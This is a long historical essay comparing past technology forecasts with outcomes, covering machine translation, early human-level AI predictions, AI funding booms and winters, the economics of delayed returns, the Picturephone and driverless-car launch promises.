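Research continued in Canada, France and Germany. Hutchins (2005) explains in *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* that demand had changed. In the 1960s it came from a few American and Soviet scientists who wanted a rough idea of what foreign papers contained. By the mid-1970s it came from governments and companies that worked in several languages and had more to translate than their translators could handle.

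A Canadian system called Meteo began translating weather reports in 1976. Forecasters use a small vocabulary and repeat the same kinds of sentence, so Meteo's designers, like Dostert's team with chemistry, could cover nearly everything the system would have to translate. Systran handled a much wider range of texts, with rougher results. The US Air Force installed it in 1970, only four years after ALPAC reported, and the European Commission adopted it in 1976. Its creator, Peter Toma, had worked on the Georgetown project, and one of the bad samples that ALPAC printed probably came from a forerunner of Systran.

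Tools for human translators spread too, as Bar-Hillel and ALPAC had recommended. The German armed forces already had a computer that printed a list of the technical terms in each document, with their translations. In a small trial, translators took 66% more time on average without the list and made a third fewer errors with it. In Luxembourg, the European Coal and Steel Community used a computer to find earlier sentences similar to the one a translator was working on. By the 1990s, many professional translators used software that combined these functions.

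### From rules to statistics to neural networks

Around 1990 a group at IBM tried translating without any grammar rules. They gave a computer the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French, and had it estimate from the matching sentences how often each word corresponded to each other word. To translate a sentence *s*, their program looked for the sentence *t* that maximised

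P(t) × P(s | t)

P(t) is the probability of the sentence *t* in ordinary text, which the program estimated from short runs of words. P(s | t) is the probability that a translator given *t* would produce *s*.

Suppose such a program is translating Bar-Hillel's sentence into French, where a writing pen is a *stylo* and a playpen is a *parc*. The numbers in this example are invented. *Dans le parc* is 100 times as common in French as *dans le stylo*, because *parc* also means "park". Translators render *stylo* as "pen" 90% of the time and *parc* as "pen" 2% of the time. The scores are 1 × 0.90 = 0.9 for *stylo* and 100 × 0.02 = 2 for *parc*, so the program correctly chooses *parc*. But it would also choose *parc* for "The ink was in the pen", because it scores only three words at a time and the word "ink" doesn't affect the result.

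Statistical systems came to dominate research as large collections of translated text became available (Hutchins 2010, *Machine Translation*). Google launched a free statistical system in 2006. Ten years later, still using mostly statistical methods, it had more than 500 million users and translated over 100 billion words a day, compared with about 100,000 for the Air Force system of 1964.

Google began replacing its statistical system with a neural network in 2016. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers and repeatedly adjusts the list to take account of the other words. In the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, the weight that word *i* gives to word *j* is

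wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

where *q* and *k* are lists of *d* numbers that the network calculates for each word. The ink can therefore affect how the network represents "pen", even from several sentences away. The network then produces the translation one word at a time. In training, a computer changes the network's internal numbers so that the word a human translator actually wrote becomes more probable. Today's large language models use the same design, but they learn mostly from ordinary text in many languages, which also teaches them a great deal about boxes and pens.

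Nobody could have done IBM's statistical translation work in 1954. The idea of using statistics already existed to some extent, since Weaver had suggested borrowing from codebreaking and information theory, though Bar-Hillel's 1960 review criticised the "overestimation of statistics". Even the data might have been obtainable. IBM used about 1.8 million pairs of sentences, or some 72 million words if sentences averaged twenty words. Typing them all in would have cost about $300,000 at the Air Force's rate of $4.10 per 1,000 words.

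The computers of the time, however, were far too small and slow. The IBM 701 used in the demonstration had at most 18 kilobytes of fast memory, and the parliamentary text would have filled it more than 20,000 times. It could do 2,000 multiplications a second. Training the larger transformer of 2017 took about 2 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, roughly half of them multiplications, and the 701 would have needed more than 100 million years for the multiplications alone. A larger budget in the 1960s might have produced better rules and dictionaries, but it couldn't have bought enough computing power to train such a model.

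### When machine translation arrived

| Level of arrival | Date | Years after 1959 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | 1954 | None |
| First working product | 1963–64, at a European nuclear laboratory and the US Air Force | 4–5 |
| Competes on cost, weather reports | 1976 | 17 |
| Competes on cost, general technical text | About 2006–2016 | 47–57 |
| Large change in the economy | Not yet | At least 67 |

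The machine translation Dostert forecast arrived either slightly late or about half a century late, depending on the quality required. He had in mind "clear, complete statements in intelligible language" that an editor would need to change only for style. The systems of the 1960s fell far short of this. Statistical systems sometimes achieved it between similar languages, and neural networks often did, so a fair estimate of the delay is about fifty years.

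The last row is a matter of judgment. Billions of people can now read websites in foreign languages and use a phone to translate conversations, but translation is a small industry, and cheap translation alone has not transformed the economy.

### Quality and jobs today

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) hosts the field's main competition every year. In 2025 the organisers tested 60 systems and deliberately chose harder texts (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

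Evaluators at WMT also score human translations alongside machine translations. In 2022 and 2023, a human translation came first in five of six language pairs, according to *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026). In 2024, the best system beat the human translations in all three pairs, and for English to Spanish the human translation came eighth out of fifteen. Evaluators found errors in 19% to 87% of the passages in these human translations, depending on the language pair and year. The best systems can therefore beat an ordinary paid translation, but that doesn't mean they can beat an excellent translator.

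Results from 2026 suggest that people can still improve on a machine's draft. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), machine translations corrected by a person ranked highest, and translations people wrote from scratch ranked in the middle. But the judge was an AI system, which may prefer translations that stay close to the original wording.

Quality still depends on the language and the system. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) used automatic scores to choose the best of seven models' translations of each document. When this method chose a translation by a leading commercial model, human judges scored it within two points out of 100 of the strongest systems in the competition. When it chose one by a smaller model built for translation, the result was 14 to 17 points worse. In an early version of the experiment, the automatic scores ranked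 a translation in the wrong language, usually Russian, as the best for 54 of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh.

Translation jobs lasted through the decades of delay but are now under pressure. ALPAC estimated that the United States had fewer than 5,000 translators, including part-timers. In 2024 the country had about 75,000 jobs for translators and interpreters. A young translator who changed careers in 1954 because of Dostert's forecast would have missed a full career in a growing occupation.

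In a 2025 study of American local labour markets, the economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes found that translator employment had grown more slowly where more people used Google Translate. They estimated that employers would otherwise have created about 28,000 more translation jobs between 2010 and 2023, which is consistent with the occupation still growing. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors in Britain, 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics nevertheless expects the number of translators and interpreters to rise by about 2% between 2024 and 2034. That looks optimistic now that a leading model can translate 1,000 words for less than a dollar.

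### What the first funders bought

The American agencies spent $12 million to $20 million, very roughly $140 million to $220 million in today's money. They got an Air Force service that cost more than freelancers and a Georgetown system that some scientists found useful for a quick look at Russian papers. They also indirectly helped start Systran, which people used for decades. ALPAC thought the most important result was in linguistics. When researchers programmed computers to analyse ordinary sentences, they discovered that many have several possible grammatical structures that people never notice. Hutchins says later scholars would dispute how much linguistics owed to machine translation.

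Funding the research made sense if the forecast date was right. If machine translation had halved the government's $13 million annual translation bill from 1959, the savings would have repaid even $20 million of research funding in about three years. But at an interest rate of 5%, savings that begin fifty years late are worth only about an eleventh as much. Little of the technology that finally produced them came from the early research, because neural networks use neither its dictionaries nor its grammar rules.

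### Was Bar-Hillel refuted?

In 1960 Bar-Hillel wrote that high-quality automatic translation would not come in the foreseeable future, and it took about half a century to arrive. He was also right to warn about the last fifth of the work. Researchers had rough translations by 1964 but needed most of the next fifty years to make them read well.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was wrong that no imaginable program could determine that "pen" means an enclosure in "The box was in the pen", and wrong in 1962 to say "never". Current models translate the sentence easily. This is weak evidence by itself, because the example is famous and the models were probably trained on discussions of it, but they also do well on new texts at WMT, the annual machine translation conference.

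Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that machine translation was difficult because a translator needs to know about the world as well as about words. That explanation has held up better than his conclusion that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. Machine translation became good when computers could learn a vast amount about the world from text. Bar-Hillel had considered giving computers such knowledge, but he dismissed the idea because he assumed that people would have to write an encyclopedia and the rules for using it.

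## Human-level AI as forecast in the 1950s and 1960s

Several of the most prominent early AI researchers expected human-level AI within about ten to thirty years, and people who doubt today's AI forecasts often quote their predictions. Most of these quotations are genuine, but some mean less than they appear to, and the most dramatic one is probably invented.

### What the founders forecast

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist in Pittsburgh, gave a talk to the Operations Research Society of America, written with his colleague Allen Newell. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), contains four forecasts for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Simon also expected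 computers to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", but he gave no date. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of the talk.

In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the originals of many early forecasts, thinks people read too much into this sentence. He doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to argue that people would keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face.

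But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better. Suppose a machine does accounts a hundred times as fast as a person and repairs roofs twice as fast. If machines are scarce, a firm will use them all for accounts and hire people to repair its roofs. Simon's sentence therefore seems to be a forecast of human-level AI by 1980, which makes it 46 years late so far. He was not forecasting transformative AI, because he expected people to keep working in much the same organisations.

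I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, made the most careful forecasts. In a 1959 lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. This guess assumed that someone would build one within a hundred years, which he thought was "odds on", meaning more likely than not. If he meant 60%, he was also giving a 40% chance that no one would build one by 2059.

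In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good forecast human-level AI for 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined such a machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, and thought it would probably arrive by 2000. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years. His central date became about fifteen years later between 1959 and 1970.

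Marvin Minsky of MIT, another founder of the field, wrote in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. He was 33, so he could have meant fifty years, and the forecast is too vague and distant to count as imminent. In *Computation*, Minsky (1967) was bolder, and was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved".

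| Forecast | What would arrive | Due date | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | Four specific achievements | 1967 | Clear and in print |
| Good, 1959 | A useful artificial brain | 1989 | Clear, but conditional |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines capable of any human work | 1980 | Genuine, often quoted without its context |
| Minsky, 1961 | Machines more intelligent than people | None | Genuine, but only a "may" |
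| Good, 1962 | A machine as able as Newton or better | 1978 | Clear, offered as a guess |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | Clear, "more probable than not" |
| Minsky, 1967 | AI "substantially solved" | About 1992–97 | Genuine, with a vague date |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 2004 | Clear, with a range |
| Minsky in *Life*, 1970 | A machine as intelligent as an average person | 1978 | Doubtful |

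### The *Life* magazine quotation

The last forecast in the table comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. It quoted Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky predicted it would then educate itself and reach genius level within months. Darrach reported that other researchers thought this a little wishful and asked for fifteen years.

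Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print. Darrach's article also describes him following the robot down a corridor at about four miles an hour and watching it push a block off a platform. Bert Raphael, one of the robot's builders, said the team was changing computers throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything to him. The historian Daniel Crevier says the robot could barely get along a straight corridor. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

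Minsky's later account is weaker evidence. He recalled agreeing with John McCarthy, who ran the AI laboratory at Stanford, that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of McCarthy giving such a range before 1977, or of Minsky endorsing it before 1981. Still, three to eight years would have been a large change from the "generation" Minsky had predicted in print in 1967. The three-to-eight-year quotation is too doubtful to use, and so is the fifteen-year estimate, which Darrach did not attribute to anyone by name.

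McCarthy may have been just as optimistic at first. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had started the Stanford project in 1963 hoping to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Moravec's account is second-hand and was written 25 years later, but McCarthy did say in 2006 that AI had turned out harder than he expected.

### Simon's four forecasts scored

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, thirty years later than Simon had forecast. The official title was not at stake, but Simon had allowed for rules that kept computers out of the championship, so it is fair to say his forecast came true in 1997. Other researchers shared his optimism about chess. In 1968 McCarthy bet the chess master David Levy £500 that a program would beat Levy within ten years, and lost.

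The forecast that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" should count as fulfilled only if the computer found the argument itself, rather than just checking cases for people, and if mathematicians already wanted the result.

Simon and Newell's own program, the Logic Theorist, had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on logic, but these were already known. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. The result was important, but Appel and Haken devised the argument themselves and used the computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. The first good candidate for the theorem Simon had forecast came in 1996, when a program at Argonne National Laboratory searched for about eight days and proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra from the 1930s that several good mathematicians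 had failed to answer. On a lenient reading, this fulfilled Simon's forecast 29 years late, but few mathematicians would put the Robbins conjecture among the important theorems of the century.

AI systems removed the doubt in 2026. In February, they solved more than half of ten research questions that mathematicians had chosen because they were absent from the systems' training data, according to *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* reports that in May an OpenAI model refuted Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, and that a Google DeepMind system then settled nine more of Erdős's problems. OpenAI followed with ten results on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how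 many problems it had spent $2,000 on without getting a result.

On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is as hard as solving the problem exactly. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years and found OpenAI's paper almost unreadable without AI help. But Simon's forecast did not require a readable proof, and a computer has checked this one in Lean, a language that lets software verify each step.

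Simon's words can fairly be read as requiring a computer to discover a theorem, not only to prove a conjecture that people had already thought of. Some of the October results meet that stricter reading. In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any quantum operation quickly if it had the right ordinary function to consult. The AI proved that it could, the opposite of what most experts expected.

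The Riemann hypothesis meets the forecast's requirement that the theorem be important. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers all lie on one line. AI first proved that they lie within 3/8 of the line, and human experts worked through a proof of this weaker kind (Quanta Magazine 2026, *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*). On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, released a proof of the full hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Within a day dozens of people had compiled it and several independent programs had checked it (Lean and Mathlib communities 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI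 separately proved a well-known conjecture about the difficulty of computing certain formulas, which researchers had regarded since the 1970s as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem (Aaronson 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). On a strict reading, the theorem forecast came true in 2026, 59 years late.

The music forecast is hard to score because critics never agreed on a test. Simon had some grounds for it, since a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in 1957 and a "competent judge" had told him the result was aesthetically interesting. The strongest early case is a program that the composer David Cope developed in the 1980s and 1990s to imitate classical composers. At a concert in Oregon in 1997, the audience mistook one of its pieces for Bach. If an imitation counts, this forecast also came true about thirty years late.

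Simon forecast that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs." He had noticed a real trend, since many psychologists did start to describe the mind as something that processes information. But 59 years after the forecast's due date, most theories in psychology are still verbal or statistical.

### Why they expected it so soon

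Researchers in the 1950s thought that a few general principles underlay all intelligence and that chess was a good place to find them. They expected that if they could work out how a great player thinks, they could apply the answer elsewhere. They also thought psychologists would explain human thinking within a matter of years.

Early programs encouraged these forecasts. By 1957 computers could play a fair game of checkers, design small electric motors to a customer's specification and learn to tell the letter O from the letter A. Simon and Newell's next program, the General Problem Solver, used a method called means-ends analysis. The program compared its position with the goal, looked for an action that would reduce the difference, and set a smaller goal if something blocked that action. People do seem to reason like this, and Pamela McCorduck writes in her chapter *Allen Newell* that most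 people since Aristotle had regarded reasoning as the glory of human intelligence.

These methods worked on small problems because they made the search manageable. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking eight moves ahead (four by each side) means considering 35⁸, or about 2 trillion, sequences. A rule of thumb that picks the five most promising moves each time cuts this to 5⁸, or about 390,000. Reductions this large made such rules look like the key to intelligence.

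But most useful problems take more than eight steps. At twenty steps, even five choices per step produce 95 trillion sequences. Researchers came to call this growth the combinatorial explosion. The rule of thumb can also discard the right answer. If it keeps the right choice 95% of the time at each step, the right answer will survive all twenty steps only 36% of the time. Simon had admitted in his talk that successful programs were "still very few". After the first successes, Newell spent much of his career trying to overcome the programs' inflexibility, according to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (1997).

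Good instead argued from evolution. It took billions of years to produce a baby but spent only about a million of them on the human form, so he thought the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then take many times the money, and one with that of a baby Newton only slightly more. This is a decent argument that human-level AI might come soon after lizard-level AI, but it gives no reason to expect lizard-level AI by the 1970s.

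### Dreyfus's objection

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the whole approach in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND that he later expanded into the book *What Computers Can't Do*. He noticed that work on game playing, translation, problem solving and pattern recognition had in each case succeeded quickly on simple problems and then stalled, yet researchers kept treating the early success as the start of steady progress.

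Dreyfus thought this happened because people don't make sense of a problem by searching through possibilities. A good chess player notices that one side of the board looks weak and only then starts calculating. Someone reading a sentence usually takes the right meaning from the situation without considering the others. A programmer who wants a computer to do this with rules has to supply rules for deciding which facts matter. But the computer then needs more rules for when to apply those rules, and so on. People avoid this regress because they already understand the situation they are in.

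AI researchers mostly ignored the report or misrepresented it, and were delighted when an MIT chess program beat Dreyfus in 1967. Historians still disagree about him. Muehlhauser got the impression from McCorduck's history that Dreyfus was badly informed, but after reading the 1965 report himself, he concluded that its criticisms were "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons".

Dreyfus's criticism seems right about the programs of the 1960s, but chess was a poor example for his case. Deep Blue won by examining about 200 million positions a second, the kind of counting he thought good players avoid. It could do nothing but play chess, so the field's founders were also wrong that mastering chess would explain the rest of thought. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when his argument applied only to a computer following hand-written rules. Today's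 neural networks run on digital computers and handle context well because they learn it from examples. Like Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus was much better at explaining why existing methods failed than at predicting what computers could never do.

### Could an outsider have known?

In 1961, officials deciding whether to fund AI and students considering a career in it could have heard both sides. At a panel discussion that year, McCarthy told John Pierce, who later chaired ALPAC, that Pierce's picture of computing was "almost completely false" because he was judging by the machines of the day. Minsky said programs were solving problems ten times harder than those of two or three years before. He thought it possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone is nearly three million times faster than a 704. Pierce,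 who admitted he was no expert, asked how long he would have to wait for machine intelligence and whether he would live to see it.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was on the same panel. He thought that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new kind of computer, in which large groups of components worked together and no single one had an easily described function, a description that fits neural networks well. In 1963 he wrote that machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future" and might never arrive. He also expected little from simulated networks of nerve cells for ten or twenty years, partly because they had a few thousand cells and the brain has billions.

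Muehlhauser asked himself which side he would have taken. He thinks he might well have believed Simon and Minsky after less than 15 hours of study, but would probably have been closer to Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. He admits that he can't unlearn what happened next, which seriously weakens the exercise. Shannon's reputation was as high as anyone's, but an outsider could just as reasonably have preferred the people who were writing the programs.

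Specialist knowledge of one task seems to have helped people doubt the forecasts. A chess player who read the papers behind Simon's forecast recalled, in a passage on Chessprogramming's *Herbert Simon*, that he laughed at the forecast because he knew too much about chess. An outsider could also have asked how the method that proved simple theorems would learn to read a newspaper, and noticed that nobody had a detailed answer. That was enough to doubt a ten-year forecast, but it gave no way of telling whether the right date was 1990 or 2090, and the sceptics didn't offer one either.

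The optimists were also fewer than their fame suggests. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI papers gave no dates for human-level AI. A US Air Force study group expected that machines could not do much militarily important thinking alone until 1980. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who reported this estimate in 1960, expected a period of perhaps fifteen years in which people and computers would work best together, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

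### The Lighthill report and the first winter

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician known for his work on fluids, to review AI. His report, published the following year, approved of automating particular industrial tasks and of using computers to study the brain. He was scathing about the general-purpose robots and programs that were supposed to connect the two, and blamed the combinatorial explosion for their failure to progress beyond toy problems. The British government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

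Funding in the United States also changed. A 1969 law, the Mansfield Amendment, required the Defense Department to fund only research with a direct military purpose, so its research agency, DARPA, could no longer give good scientists money and wait for results. Between 1971 and 1976, DARPA spent about $15 million on computers that could understand speech. A system at Carnegie Mellon University met the goal of a 1,000-word vocabulary, but DARPA ended the programme because the system was too slow and too restricted for practical use.

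Many histories call this the first "AI winter" and date it from about 1973, but historians disagree about whether there was one. Russell and Norvig's standard textbook describes 1966 to 1973 as "a dose of reality". Nils Nilsson, who worked on Shakey, calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", and says that the promise of applications kept total funding up despite the Lighthill report and the Mansfield Amendment. Danny Hillis, later a computer designer, remembered that the MIT laboratory was growing explosively when he arrived in 1974, but a few years later the problems there looked harder, and the simple demonstrations had turned out to be only demonstrations. British researchers certainly had a winter, as did anyone working on neural networks or machine translation, but Americans working on practical systems may hardly have noticed it.

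There is less disagreement that forecasters became more cautious in the 1970s. By 1972 about three-quarters of the computer scientists in Michie's survey expected human-level AI to take more than twenty years. The main collection of published forecasts is incomplete, but it contains only three from individuals between 1971 and 1992, all projected from how fast computers were improving. McCarthy's answers from the period show the same retreat. In 1977 he said human-level AI would need "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and would take between five and 500 years, a range too wide to be useful for planning.

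### The method that eventually worked

Researchers already had an early version of the method behind today's AI. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned from examples. Good's 1959 lecture was about the perceptron. In 1969 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons could not do some very easy tasks.

One such task is to respond when exactly one of two inputs is on. A single artificial nerve cell multiplies its inputs, x₁ and x₂, by the weights w₁ and w₂, and fires if

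w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ

where θ is a threshold. To fire for either input alone, it needs w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. To stay silent when both are off, it needs θ ≥ 0. Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ, which is at least θ, so the cell must also fire when both inputs are on. No choice of weights avoids this.

A network with an extra layer of cells can do the task easily, but in 1969 nobody had a good way to train one. Funding for neural networks soon fell to almost nothing. In 1986 a group that included Geoffrey Hinton popularised backpropagation, which works backwards from a network's error to calculate how much to change each weight. Networks were still usually too small to compete with other methods, and they needed far more data and much faster chips. In 2012 a network trained on graphics processors won an image recognition contest by a wide margin, and the transformer followed in 2017.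 More money for neural networks in the 1970s might have produced a good training method ten years sooner, but as with machine translation, computers would still have been much too slow for the large networks that eventually worked.

### The investments of the 1980s

Businesses began to invest heavily in AI around 1980, when some of it started to make money. The main product was the *expert system*, a program that applied hundreds or thousands of if-then rules to one narrow job. Staff wrote the rules by interviewing people who did the job well. The first commercial success, R1, checked orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation to make sure each customer's computer had the right parts. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, which saved it about $10 million a year. The AI industry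 grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

Expert systems were expensive to keep up to date. R1 grew to thousands of rules, and because Digital kept changing its products, staff had to rewrite a large share of the rules every year. A new rule could also conflict with an old one, as in the translation programs of the 1950s. Companies that had a stable, narrow and valuable job for an expert system benefited from it, but many others abandoned theirs. The useful part of the technology survived in ordinary business software, though people stopped calling it AI.

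Makers of Lisp machines fared worse. Lisp was the main programming language for AI, and it ran slowly on ordinary computers, so companies such as Symbolics built special ones for it, often at more than $50,000 each. By the mid-1980s the industry was worth around half a billion dollars, but its advantage depended on ordinary computers staying slow. If a Lisp machine was four times as fast as a cheap workstation whose speed doubled every two years, the workstation would catch up in four years, leaving little time to design a replacement and earn back the cost. Sales collapsed from 1987, and Symbolics went bankrupt in 1993. The hardware became worthless, but programmers kept many of the ideas developed on it, including tools for editing and correcting a program while it runs.

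Japan's government made a similar bet on its Fifth Generation project, which it announced in 1981 and funded with about ¥54 billion (over $400 million) from 1982 to 1992. Engineers were to build computers that used many processors at once to reason by logic. The early plans included a translation system with a 100,000-word vocabulary and 90% accuracy. The engineers built working parallel machines, but few people wanted them because ordinary computers were cheaper and ran ordinary software. In 1992 the government gave the project's software away. The project also trained a generation of computer scientists, which may have been its most valuable result.

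The project alarmed other governments. Britain replaced some of the funding lost after the Lighthill report with the Alvey programme, which spent about £350 million of public and private money on computing, only part of it on AI. In the United States, DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. The agency wanted a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The vehicle reached about 20 kilometres an hour on a test road, far short of what the army needed, and DARPA cut the AI work sharply in the late 1980s.

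Some of that work lasted. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon used a van from the driving programme to test a small neural network that learned to steer by watching a person drive, and later self-driving cars owe a good deal to their work. DARPA also funded DART, a planning program that helped the army schedule transport during the 1991 Gulf War. DART saved planners a great deal of time, and DARPA said that the program alone had repaid thirty years of spending on AI, though the agency had an obvious interest in saying so.

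Most of these investors were not betting on human-level AI. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow products, and that researchers who remembered the 1960s tried to restrain it. In 1984 Minsky and Roger Schank complained that expert systems relied on twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. Drew McDermott opened a panel that year by warning of an "AI winter" if expectations stayed too high. The market for Lisp machines collapsed about three years later.

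The clearest exception was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984 at an American research consortium formed in response to the Japanese project. Lenat thought computers lacked common sense, and that people could supply it by writing down millions of everyday facts, such as that a person who dies stays dead. This was very close to the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had dismissed in 1960. Lenat's staff worked on Cyc for decades and sold some specialised systems based on it, but it never produced the general intelligence he had hoped for.

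## What happened to money invested on an expected date

Investors can be right about a technology and still lose most of their money because it arrives late. Suppose someone puts 100 into a company when other investments of similar risk pay 10% a year. If the company returns 300 after five years, that return is worth

300 / 1.1⁵ = 186

in today's money, a gain of 86. If the same 300 comes after 25 years, it is worth only

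300 / 1.1²⁵ = 28

The investor has turned 100 into 300, but other investments would have turned it into 1,083 by then, so the investor has 72% less than they could have had. The investment does worse than the alternatives once the return is more than about six and a half years late.

Delays often cost more than this because somebody has to keep funding the company. If the investor pays another 5 a year from year 6 to year 25, those payments cost 26 in today's money, nearly all of the remaining 28. An investor who thinks the early and late dates are equally likely, and ignores these extra payments, should expect 107 back for every 100 invested, which barely justifies investing.

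The result also depends on who is investing. A government that discounts future returns at 4% a year would value the late return at 113, a small gain. The public can therefore tolerate a delay that could ruin a private company.

### The Picturephone

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, spent about $500 million (about $4.5 billion in 2022 dollars) developing a video telephone called the Picturephone, according to NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone*. In 1964 it showed a prototype at the New York World's Fair and opened public booths in three cities, where a three-minute call cost $16 to $27. It launched a version for offices and homes in Pittsburgh on 30 June 1970.

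AT&T officials predicted that the Picturephone would have 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*. Digital Trends gives a lower forecast of 50,000 for 1975 but the same million for 1980. A year after the launch, Pittsburgh had 33 sets. AT&T conceded that most homes would probably not want one until the 1990s, and in 1973 it stopped trying to sell the service nationwide.

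The Picturephone was a poor product by later standards. It showed a black-and-white image on a screen about five inches square, and needed three pairs of wires and an amplifier every mile. The picture used about 300 times as much transmission capacity as the sound. According to NYU Poly Archives' *The Picturephone Mod II*, the equipment and service cost $160 a month, plus a per-minute charge.

In *Anatomy of a failure*, Noll nevertheless considers the technology an impressive success. He argues that it failed in the market because most people were satisfied with ordinary telephone calls, and that engineering and price had little to do with it. This is hard to judge from the launch itself. With 33 sets in the city and no long-distance service, each owner could call at most 32 others, so even someone who loved video calls had little reason to subscribe.

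Later events suggest that price mattered more than Noll allowed. AT&T tried again in 1992 with a colour videophone at $1,500. "The time is right. The price is right. The technology is right," one of its executives said, according to Flashbak. It also failed, as did a wireless version in 2000. Skype added free video to its internet calls in 2006, Apple put FaceTime on its phones in 2010, and in April 2020 Zoom counted 300 million meeting participants a day. People used video calling once it cost nothing extra on a device they already owned.

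Video calls became common about 25 years after the date by which AT&T had expected a million subscribers. The government had broken up AT&T in 1984, and in 2005 one of its former regional companies bought what was left. Many video calls travelled over telephone companies' lines, but other firms owned the video calling services.

After the 2000 failure, *Invention & Technology* made the opposite mistake by calling the Picturephone the technology of the future that "always will be". It argued that there was no real need for it, a judgment that proved wrong in less than a decade.

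### Driverless cars

Carmakers divide automation into levels. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver must keep watching. At Level 3 the driver can look away until the car signals them to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver within a defined area, so a company can run it as a taxi without paying anyone to sit in it.

In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have a "high-volume" Level 4 car for ride services in 2021, in a press release reprinted by Electrek (2016). The next year it committed $1 billion to the start-up Argo AI. General Motors (GM) had already bought another start-up, Cruise, for more than $1 billion. In November 2017 GM told investors that it planned to launch fleets of driverless taxis in several dense cities in 2019, according to The Star's *GM plans large-scale launch of self-driving cars in US cities in 2019* (2017). GM's president, Dan Ammann, said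 one such car could eventually bring in several hundred thousand dollars over its life, compared with about $30,000 for an average vehicle.

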